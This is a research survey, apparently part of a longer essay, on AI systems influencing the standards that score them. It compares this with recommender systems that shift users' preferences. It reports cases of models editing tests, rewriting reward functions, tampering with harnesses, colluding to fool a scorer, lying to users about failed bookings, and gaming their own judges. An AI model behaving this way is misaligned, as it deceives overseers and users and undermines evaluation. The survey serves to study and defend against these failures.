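*Reward hacking* is a broader term that covers most ways of getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts it by what the model exploits: a surface feature such as length, a shortcut in reasoning, a bias in the evaluator, or the environment, such as the tests and logs. The survey places reward tampering in the environment category and the manipulation of judge models in the evaluator category. Canon steering also acts on evaluators,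 but it gives them new preferences instead of exploiting the biases they already have. The survey defines reward hacking by the gap between a score and a true objective, so applying the term requires the same outside standard that a practice may lack.

### Language models and their own scores

Language models sometimes interfere with the systems that score them, but this is not evidence that they change a community's values. When a model edits a test so that broken code passes, programmers still agree that the code is broken, and researchers rely on that agreement to identify the cheating.

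In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of realistic software problems, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On simpler programming puzzles with one wrong result, it passed 2.9%.

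Some models cheated by rewriting the tests, which is tampering. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, which is gaming. On the tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods.

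When honest success is possible, the rates can be much lower. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multistep tasks that they could complete honestly, in an environment that also contained shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models tampered with the evaluation less often than they faked or skipped earlier steps, or found answers in leftover files. In one case of tampering, a model told to speed up a program reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster.

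Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and no model's rate fell. The worked model of fiction is similar, since steering looks better to an AI when learning to write with more depth is hard. But finding a shortcut in a folder within minutes is far easier than changing readers' taste.

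Reward hacking rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, because they depend heavily on what opportunities the researchers give the agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs across seven agents. An agent can also take a planted shortcut without changing the scoring rule.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested tampering more directly by asking agents to improve a machine learning model's test score and leaving the scoring code where the agents could edit it. The agents tried to alter the evaluation in about half of the runs without being told to. When the researchers computed the score with a protected copy of the code, none of these attempts affected it. They tested only two small open models and counted any edit to the main evaluation file as an attempt. Their solution also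 has no obvious equivalent for readers, because protecting a community's taste from change would stop the community from learning.

Training can also make tampering more likely in situations a model has not seen. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. In a new environment, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against such behavior did not eliminate it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review this experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", partly because such experiments use artificial conditions. Their review covers models up to mid-2025.

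Evidence also comes from settings that were not designed to elicit tampering. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with an automated scorer.

The closest parallel to canon steering comes from agents that improve themselves by editing their own *harness*, the code that runs a model, measures its results and decides which version to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI auditor to examine published records from four such systems and one automated research system. The auditor flagged tampering in all five, in 18% to 85% of iterations. In a test with planted examples, it had caught about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless edits.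 The paper defines tampering broadly, including faulty records and missing data as well as inflated scores, and an edit can count even if it didn't help the agent.

In the two systems with the longest runs, some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An edit to the scoring or selection code can influence which version survives, and later versions then inherit the edit. Taste can be passed on similarly when readers who learned to prefer polish become editors and choose the next books. Unlike with taste, an engineer who suspects that the harness has been altered can run the agent on a clean copy of the original test.

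## The comparison with recommender systems that change their users

Influence on a person's taste is hard to measure because there is no record of what that taste would have been without it. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on services such as YouTube, TikTok and X. A platform typically rewards its recommender for *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes and time spent. Like the AI novelist, the recommender earns its reward from people whose preferences its output can change.

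### How engagement can reward a change of taste

Suppose a platform uses reinforcement learning to maximize a user's clicks over many sessions. The user clicks on the recommended videos they like, and watching them slightly changes the user's tastes, which affects their clicks in later sessions. Because training credits early recommendations with later clicks, it reinforces recommendations that leave the user easier to please.

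Some tastes are easier for a recommender to please than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the DR-MDP, gives two possible reasons. The platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender also wastes fewer suggestions on a predictable user, such as someone who will watch anything about one football club, than on someone whose interests change every week.

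Like the AI novelist, the recommender can learn this without representing anyone's taste or planning to change it. It may store only a record of what it showed and what the user clicked. A clickbait headline gets its click immediately, but a change in taste usually brings more clicks only later, so whether the recommender learns to change tastes depends partly on how far ahead its objective counts clicks.

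Engagement also depends on the user's current preferences, so a recommender could completely overwrite their original ones and still score well, as long as the user kept clicking.

### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) built a small version of this problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. It trains on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterward, up to a limit of 75%.

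A rough calculation shows why this rule creates an incentive to change the user's preferences. If the strong left user's preferences never changed, 30 left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the 75% limit, those eight would together earn only 0.8 clicks on average, but the remaining 22, all left-wing, would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

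Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it learned what they liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom its recommendations could not polarize, got articles that matched their original preferences. The recommender used the same strategies with partisan users who were not included in its training.

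Repeated training runs arrived at the polarizing policy even though it did not earn much more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best so far. Simple Q-learning like this provably approaches the best policy given enough training, so even a small advantage can determine which policy it learns, but a large recommender learning from noisy data has no such guarantee.

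In the paper's terms, an algorithm *exploits* user tampering if it would have learned to act differently in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. We could apply the same test to canon steering by asking whether the AI novelist would write differently if it had trained in a world where books never changed readers' taste.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is not reward tampering, because a click is worth one point both before and after the user changes. They treat the user as part of the environment and call the problem *transition tampering*. The same description could fit the AI novelist, with readers as part of the environment and a fixed rule that turns their star ratings into reward. Under either description, the book changes readers' tastes and their tastes change the ratings, but some remedies depend on which description applies. Several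 proposals for preventing reward tampering assume that the hidden standard does not affect what the agent observes next. A recommender cannot meet this condition, since it learns what users like from their clicks.

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask how a company could detect such effects before releasing a recommender. They train a model on users' past choices, use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender, and compare the result with *safe shifts*, changes that the designers already trust. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the *natural preference shift*, the change that would happen if the user saw random recommendations.

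If u_t stands for the user's preferences at step t and x_t for the item they choose, the item's value to them is the product x_t · u_t. The distance from a safe shift is then

sum over t of the expected value of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

The distance is how much more the user values the chosen items under their actual preferences than under the safe preferences. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove harm, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

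In the simulated test, preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly if their preferences were close to 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those preferences. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 runs and scored in three ways.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
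|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items it recommended were worth nothing by users' initial preferences. The penalized version, which was rewarded equally for all three scores, got about 30% less engagement and stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted.

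Both simulations had a built-in incentive to change users. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which they expected reinforcement learning to exploit that incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves. The results show that ordinary training can find a strategy that changes users, but they don't measure how easily real content changes people.

Later theory went beyond recommender systems. The DR-MDP, introduced in 2024, covers any system whose reward depends on preferences it can influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment itself as governing how a user's preferences develop. Other researchers have run experiments on real platforms.

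### Evidence from real platforms

A feed can change what people see, how much they use the platform, or what they want. Only a change in what they want corresponds to the simulations, and only if it raises later engagement and training reinforced it for that reason.

The clearest evidence of changed attitudes comes from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party allegiance and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

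Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts users follow. People newly exposed to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing in a chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

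This asymmetry could explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no change in political attitudes. If the algorithm has its main effect when people first use it, an experiment that removes it years later will miss that effect.

The strongest evidence for stable preferences has the same limitation. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, gave about 2 million users of an Indian video platform randomly chosen posts, while 6 million kept their personalized feed. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer hateful or abusive posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. But they became 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one, and those with the strongest interest in this content sought it out. A survey precise enough to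 rule out a change of 5 percentage points found no difference in political attitudes.

Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes drive most of what they do. The drop in use supports this conclusion because it shows how much a platform can gain just by matching content to those tastes. Steering users' tastes might add little to that gain.

Research on YouTube points in the same direction. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments that manipulated video recommendations for nearly 9,000 participants and found limited effects on their views. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) warned in a working paper on this research, *Algorithmic recommendations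 have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size.

Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. When a user with partisan habits switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old habits within about 30 videos. The study used bots, which can measure what a recommender shows but have no tastes for it to change.

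Even a lasting change in behavior may not be a change in taste. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a video platform that showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender adjusted. Similarly, the success of an atmospheric novel might show that many readers had always wanted more atmosphere, and publishers would then be right to offer it.

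The sceptical reading, that recommenders mostly discover what people already want, fits most of this evidence but does not fully explain the results on X. Ranking can also change how people feel within days. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* when they reordered hostile political posts for 1,256 users of X, although they designed the ranking themselves rather than having a system learn it from engagement.

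None of these experiments tested whether a platform had learned to change its users because doing so increased later engagement. That would require comparing recommenders that differ only in the weight they give to later engagement, and then checking whether changed preferences account for any increase in it. The experiments also dealt mainly with politics and viewing habits. People may hold their political views more firmly than their taste in novels, and a few weeks of scrolling is weak evidence about the effects of years of reading.

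### When the evaluator is a community

A recommender can adapt to each user separately, but the AI novelist depends on readers who talk to one another, follow critics and learn what a good novel is from the novels around them.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a population of 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point V in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 for society as a whole and 20 for the person's local group. The assistant keeps an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the person best in their present circumstances. Apart from a little random variation, each step changes V as follows:

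change in V = w_soc · (neighbors' average − V) + α · (M − V) + w_learn · (E − V)

The three terms pull the person toward their neighbors, their assistant's estimate and their circumstances. The assistant then moves M a fraction λ of the way toward V.

Because M reflects the person's past, it holds them back when circumstances change. If E moves at a steady speed v and is the same for everyone, people end up trailing it by

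(1 + α/λ) · v / w_learn

With the default settings of α = λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05, the gap is 40 times the distance E moves in one step. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20 times, and with α = 0.5 it would be 120 times. The gap is smaller when assistants update faster. This is a form of lock-in, although the assistants gain nothing from it.

People in the model may not notice the problem, because they judge an assistant by how well it matches their current values. In a simulation of a sudden change in circumstances, people with α = 0.5 kept using their assistants heavily while both they and the assistants remained out of date, whereas people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly.

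Fiction has no obvious equivalent of E, an outside answer to which values are best. One extension of the model comes closer to the case of fiction by letting E move toward the population's average values, the way institutions respond to public opinion. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, E moves at half its original speed without the assistants' pull and at a third with the default pull. In that case, the assistants slow both the standard's development and people's adjustment to it.

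The paper also proves that mutual influence does not change the population's average values if everyone faces the same circumstances and any two connected people influence each other equally. If the steering book in the depth-and-polish example persuaded only half the readers, discussion might then bring everyone to the average weight of 0.55, but the AI's average rating would stay the same.

Critics have more influence than other readers. If one critic's opinion counted for as much as all other readers' combined, winning over that critic alone could eventually move everyone from 0.3 to 0.55. The population model has a similar result for lock-in. Tying 10% of people to outdated assistants made a random network about 10% worse at keeping up with change, but the damage was much greater in a network with a few very well-connected hubs when those hubs were the people tied to outdated assistants.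 Prize juries and journal reviewers can also be hubs, so an agent may have to change far fewer minds than the size of the community suggests.

A ranking algorithm can also mislead people about what their community values. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a field experiment on the social network Bluesky, treats this as a more important route of influence than changing people's attitudes directly.

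The model keeps the same people throughout, so it leaves out newcomers, who learn a practice's standard from its existing works. Suppose 10% of readers leave each year and their replacements, who grew up with the AI's books, start at w = 0.8, while everyone else stays at 0.3. In the fourth year the average passes 4/9, where the AI overtakes its human rival, although no reader has changed their mind. An experiment that followed the same readers would show no effect.

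The AI novelist also makes the work that people judge. A recommender chooses from what others have made, so which tastes it can easily satisfy depends partly on the existing catalog. The novelist can fill the catalog itself, and the taste it can most easily satisfy is a taste for its own strengths. It can write persuasive criticism as well. The population paper cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Neither experiment tested taste in art, and correcting a false belief is different from changing what someone enjoys.

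Separation may not protect communities that all use the same AI. Another extension of the population model gives all assistants a shared set of developer-defined values, which pulls every user toward the same point. Suppose two groups never meet, their circumstances favor +1 and −1 on some scale, and the shared value is 0. If the shared value influences the groups as strongly as their circumstances do, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them.

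## Which training setups reward moving the standard

An AI novelist could shift readers' taste under almost any kind of training. Training rewards it for doing so only if its books can change the standard, its later work is scored by the changed standard, and the training update credits the earlier book with the scores that resulted from the change. Without that credit, any shift in taste is a side effect.

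### A frozen reward model

Asking people to score every output is slow and expensive, so developers often collect a batch of human judgments, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. If they freeze this model before training the AI, the AI's books can still change what readers like, but that change does not affect the score. The weight on polish stays at 0.3, so the AI's ordinary books still score 5.5, and the steering book loses 4 points.

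An agent can still game a judge model whose standard is fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, with a fixed judge model choosing the better of two drafts. They tracked progress by giving each version of the writer a chess-style rating, based on a larger reference judge they had trained on Reddit users' votes. In one run the rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by the last step they measured. A change in the fixed judge's standard cannot explain the fall, because that judge stayed the same throughout. The writer was probably learning to write in ways that scored well with the fixed judge but not with the reference judge.

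Choosing a more accurate judge did not reliably help. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference judge more often than verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained the writer to a higher peak. Freezing has other drawbacks, because the community's own standard keeps developing, but it removes the direct reward for canon steering.

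### Ratings given after the whole interaction

Suppose instead that readers rate everything at the end. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *final reward*. It scores every step by θ_H, the standard the evaluator holds once all H steps are over:

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H − 1

Rewarding an agent based on people's judgment at the end of an interaction has some appeal, since people often judge better in retrospect. A reader who has finished a long novel can usually say more about its opening than one who has read fifty pages. But the standard people started with no longer counts, and the agent has had the whole interaction to change it.

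In the depth-and-polish example, final reward lets the AI gain from steering at any time, even with its last book. Suppose it writes two ordinary books and then the steering book. Under live ratings, it would earn 5.5 + 5.5 + 1.5 = 12.5 points, compared with 16.5 for three ordinary books, because no later book benefits from the steering. If readers score all three books afterward, the two ordinary books earn 8.0 each, and the total is 17.5 even if the steering book still scores only 1.5.

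The AI may not need a separate book to steer readers. If a preface moved readers from 0.3 to 0.8 before they rated the same novel, the novel's score would rise from 5.5 to 8.0. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his new ones. Real-time reward uses the −100, so the AI gains from influencing Bob only over more than two steps. Final reward uses the +100, so the AI gains even with a horizon of one step.

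Much training on human feedback resembles a setup that rewards moving the standard. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators read finished answers and choose the better one, and a reward model learns from their choices. Because annotators read an answer before judging it, the answer can influence their judgment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training may lead a chatbot to flatter people, sound authoritative or hide information.

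The resemblance is only partial. The same paper also lists RLHF as an example of *myopic reward*, which counts only a single step. Both descriptions fit, because most such training treats one answer as the whole episode. An answer can earn credit for changing how annotators judge it, but not how they judge next month's answers. The AI novelist would learn to write prefaces that persuade readers immediately. The reward model would also learn from those readers' ratings, so it might keep scoring such prefaces highly even when no human reads them.

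### Live user ratings over long episodes

Live ratings over many books complete all three links, as in the original depth-and-polish example and in recommenders trained on clicks over many sessions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated.

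The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement, to agree with extreme political views, and to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

The advice conversations come closest to rewarding a change in the evaluator. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. The chatbot thus got credit for later ratings that its earlier message had made possible.

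But the researchers wrote the link between the harmful act and the higher ratings into the setup, and they describe this part as unrealistic. In the other conversations, the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses users already had. A user who can't see that a booking failed will rate a lie about it highly, even though what they want from a travel agent hasn't changed.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from the personal traits in their profiles and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. An AI that wrote for individual readers could similarly steer only those whose taste was easiest to change, which would barely affect an average over all readers. Annotators are safer in this respect because the model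 usually has no information about them. It can learn only what works on people in general, though that may be enough to shift a community's standard.

Mixing in safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

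When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If an AI novelist said that a new taste was good for its readers, that would be weak evidence of why it was promoting that taste.

The experiment provides less evidence about slow changes of taste because its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to increase the harm significantly. They got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, though still without real users. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

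### Reward models retrained on fresh judgments

A developer may retrain the reward model every few months to keep up with its users' tastes. Between rounds, the AI's published books can change what readers like. Those readers' new judgments then help train the next reward model, which scores the AI's next version.

If each training round counts only the scores from its own reward model, the earlier books get no credit for moving the standard. They could still get credit if, for instance, the developer kept whichever agent had earned the most reward over several rounds.

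Even without such credit, the standard can drift. Suppose the weight on polish rises by 0.1 between rounds because readers get used to the AI's books. The same kind of book then scores 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5 in three successive rounds. Each new reward model also strengthens the next version's incentive to work on polish instead of depth, which may speed up the drift.

Retraining also does not reliably correct a standard that has already moved. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an AI has locked in a person's preferences, that person may express the same preferences again when the developer asks.

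The preferences people express also depend on how the developer asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) influenced annotators to make choices that fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of short vehicle paths. One algorithm assumed that people prefer the path that collects more points, and another assumed that they prefer the path with less *regret*, meaning that its moves come closer to the best possible ones. These assumptions sometimes favor different paths, because a path can collect points now and still lead away from the goal.

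The researchers tried three ways of influencing how people chose between paths. In one study, with 124 participants, they showed each path's points or regret next to it. In another, with ten people per group, they taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. Both methods brought choices significantly closer to the intended rule. Changing only the wording of the question also worked, but not for every rule in every setting.

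When participants moved to a new game, those trained to count points still did so to some extent, but training on regret had no significant effect. Closer conformity also did not always help the algorithm. Choices from people trained on regret produced better reward functions than choices from untrained people, but choices from people trained to count points produced comparatively poor ones.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how participants turned their values into choices, not the values themselves. The designers moved the expressed standard, and no agent earned a reward for it. But the results suggest that an AI might also move the standard by writing the guidelines and training examples for annotators, which could shift their judgments without changing any reader's taste. Annotators can push back. The paper cites earlier findings that people who believe their answers will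 shape an AI system sometimes change them to teach it the norms they want.

### A judge trained alongside the agent

A more direct loop trains the standard on the agent's own work. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to write a rubric for judging the answers to each question. A smaller, frozen model scored the answers against the rubric. Training switched every 50 steps between improving the answers and improving the rubrics.

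A rubric earned a high reward if it helped the small judge tell a better answer from a worse one:

0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0)

In one of three methods for deciding which answer was better without human judgment, the researchers treated the model's current answer as better than one it had given 20 to 100 training steps earlier. This is reasonable as long as the model keeps improving, but it also trains the rubrics to favor whatever has changed.

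Suppose training has raised the polish of answers from 8 to 9 and lowered their depth from 5 to 4. If a rubric puts weight w on polish and 1 − w on depth, the newer answer beats the older one by w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 points. A rubric writer rewarded for this margin does best by putting all the weight on polish and ignoring the lost depth. The next answers are then scored with a rubric that favors polish even more.

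The agent's output clearly affects the standard here, and the changed standard scores its later answers. But the current rubric alone determines an answer's score, with no credit for the answer's effect on later rubrics. The other two methods may also limit the standard's drift. One contrasts an answer to the actual question with an answer to a question the model guessed, and the other contrasts answers written with and without seeing the rubric.

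The loop seems to have improved the standard overall. After 500 steps, the model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1. On a set of health questions, its rubrics agreed with those of human experts 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's. Unlike fiction, however, most of the benchmarks have correct answers, so a rubric that favored empty polish would probably have shown up in the scores.

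### The fourth step in Grietzer's appendix

The appendix to Grietzer's essay in The Gradient proposes a slower version of this loop. A first reward model rates actions for some excellence x, and training produces an agent that is good at x. The developer then builds a new reward model from that agent, and human experts have to judge that it captures the concept of x better than the first one did. The developer should then be able to repeat the process.

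Grietzer reasons that a model that gets better at x may also come to understand x better. There is evidence for this in fields with correct answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared models' skill at math, factual questions and coding with their accuracy as judges of the same tasks, and found correlations from 0.71 to 0.90.

The experts can reject a reward model that has clearly gone wrong. They are less useful against canon steering, because they probably read the agent's work too. If its books have made them fonder of polish, a reward model that puts more weight on polish will match their concept of good fiction better. The appendix does not specify whether the experts should use the concept they held at the start or the one they hold now.

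A change in the standard is harder to notice when it happens in small steps. If each new reward model put 0.05 more weight on polish, the weight would go from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten rounds. Experts who would have rejected that change if it were made all at once might accept every step.

Grietzer would also bound the total reward, so that it approaches a ceiling as excellence adds up. Like the bound on *g*, this does little to prevent steering, because a plan that scores 17.5 points before the bound still ranks above one that scores 16.5.

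### An agent that judges itself

The agent can also be its own judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) had a small Qwen3 model solve grade-school math problems, then asked the same model whether each answer was correct. The reward rose with the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a model trained on the correct answers.

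After much longer training, the model's accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Its solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct and constant repetition of the final number. Each update changed the judge as well as the solver, so the model may have lowered its own standard, or it may have found a blind spot that the judge had all along.

One can separate these explanations by having the old and new judges score the same work. If J₀ is the judge before training and J₁ the judge afterward, the rise in score from an old answer to a new one is

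J₁(new) − J₀(old) = [J₀(new) − J₀(old)] + [J₁(new) − J₀(new)]

The first bracket measures the change in the work with the judge held fixed, whether that change is real improvement or gaming. The second measures the change in the judge with the work held fixed. If the AI novelist keeps writing the same kind of book while readers move from 0.3 to 0.8, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2.5. If it adds twist endings for readers who have always overrated them, the whole gain is in the first bracket.

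Several results from Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the judge had a blind spot. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two frozen judges from other model families. Adding three frozen models to the live judge did not prevent the collapse, because the solver found answers that most of the judges accepted. In training runs of ordinary length, a live judge and a frozen copy of it gave similar results. The live judge may still have changed during the long run, but the collapse can happen without such a change.

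The update also treats each reward as a fixed number, so an answer gets no credit for making the next version of the judge more lenient, even though the update may have that effect.

Giving the judge the correct answer to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. This works because the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A developer could give a judge of fiction some trusted ratings, but these would come from a particular group of readers at a particular time.

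### When judges prefer their own work

A self-judging agent may start with a standard that already favors it. *Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to prefer its own answers. Unlike canon steering, it can exist before the agent has changed anything, and it may influence which way a self-judging loop drifts.

A judge may also prefer its own work because it is better. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers of which exactly one was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer on a math problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one in the pair. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the bias. Fiction has no answer key, so it would be much harder to tell a justified preference from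 an unjustified one.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as a stand-in for quality. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than the three models chose them. The excess was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Part of the preference was for style. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same attractive style, the excess for one small Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

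Not all models favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two independent models had scored almost equally. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose a given answer in similar comparisons between other models. Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The values ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike in *Beyond the Surface*, more capable models were not reliably less biased, so a better model may not be a fairer judge of itself.

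A judge model's bias toward its own family also depends on the criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human annotators in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favored the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The average effect was smallest for safety and largest for overall quality and naturalness, broad criteria on which judgments of fiction depend heavily.

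A panel of judges from different companies may not solve the problem. In the same study, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, especially about naturalness. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. If an agent learned to write for tastes the judges share, adding more judges would not help much.

The table below assumes that each training run counts only its own rewards.

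| Setup | Can output reach the standard? | Does the changed standard score the agent's work? | Does the update credit the earlier act? | Does training reward steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Readers' standard only | No | No | No, but gaming can pay |
| Ratings after the whole interaction | Yes | Yes, including earlier steps | Yes, within the interaction | Yes, within the interaction |
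| Live user ratings over long episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the gain exceeds the cost |
| Reward model retrained on fresh judgments | Yes, between rounds | Yes, in the next round | No | No, but the standard can drift |
| Judge trained alongside the agent (EvoLM) | Yes, through the training pairs | Yes | No | No, but the standard can drift |
| Agent that judges itself, live | Yes, through shared weights | Yes | No | No, but the standard can drift and gaming can pay |

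## Whether short-sighted training removes the incentive

Live ratings over many books reward steering because training credits the steering book with later scores. *Myopic training* reinforces each action only for its immediate reward, so in the depth-and-polish example, the AI never learns to give up 4 points now for higher scores later. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, well below the level at which steering increases the total discounted reward.

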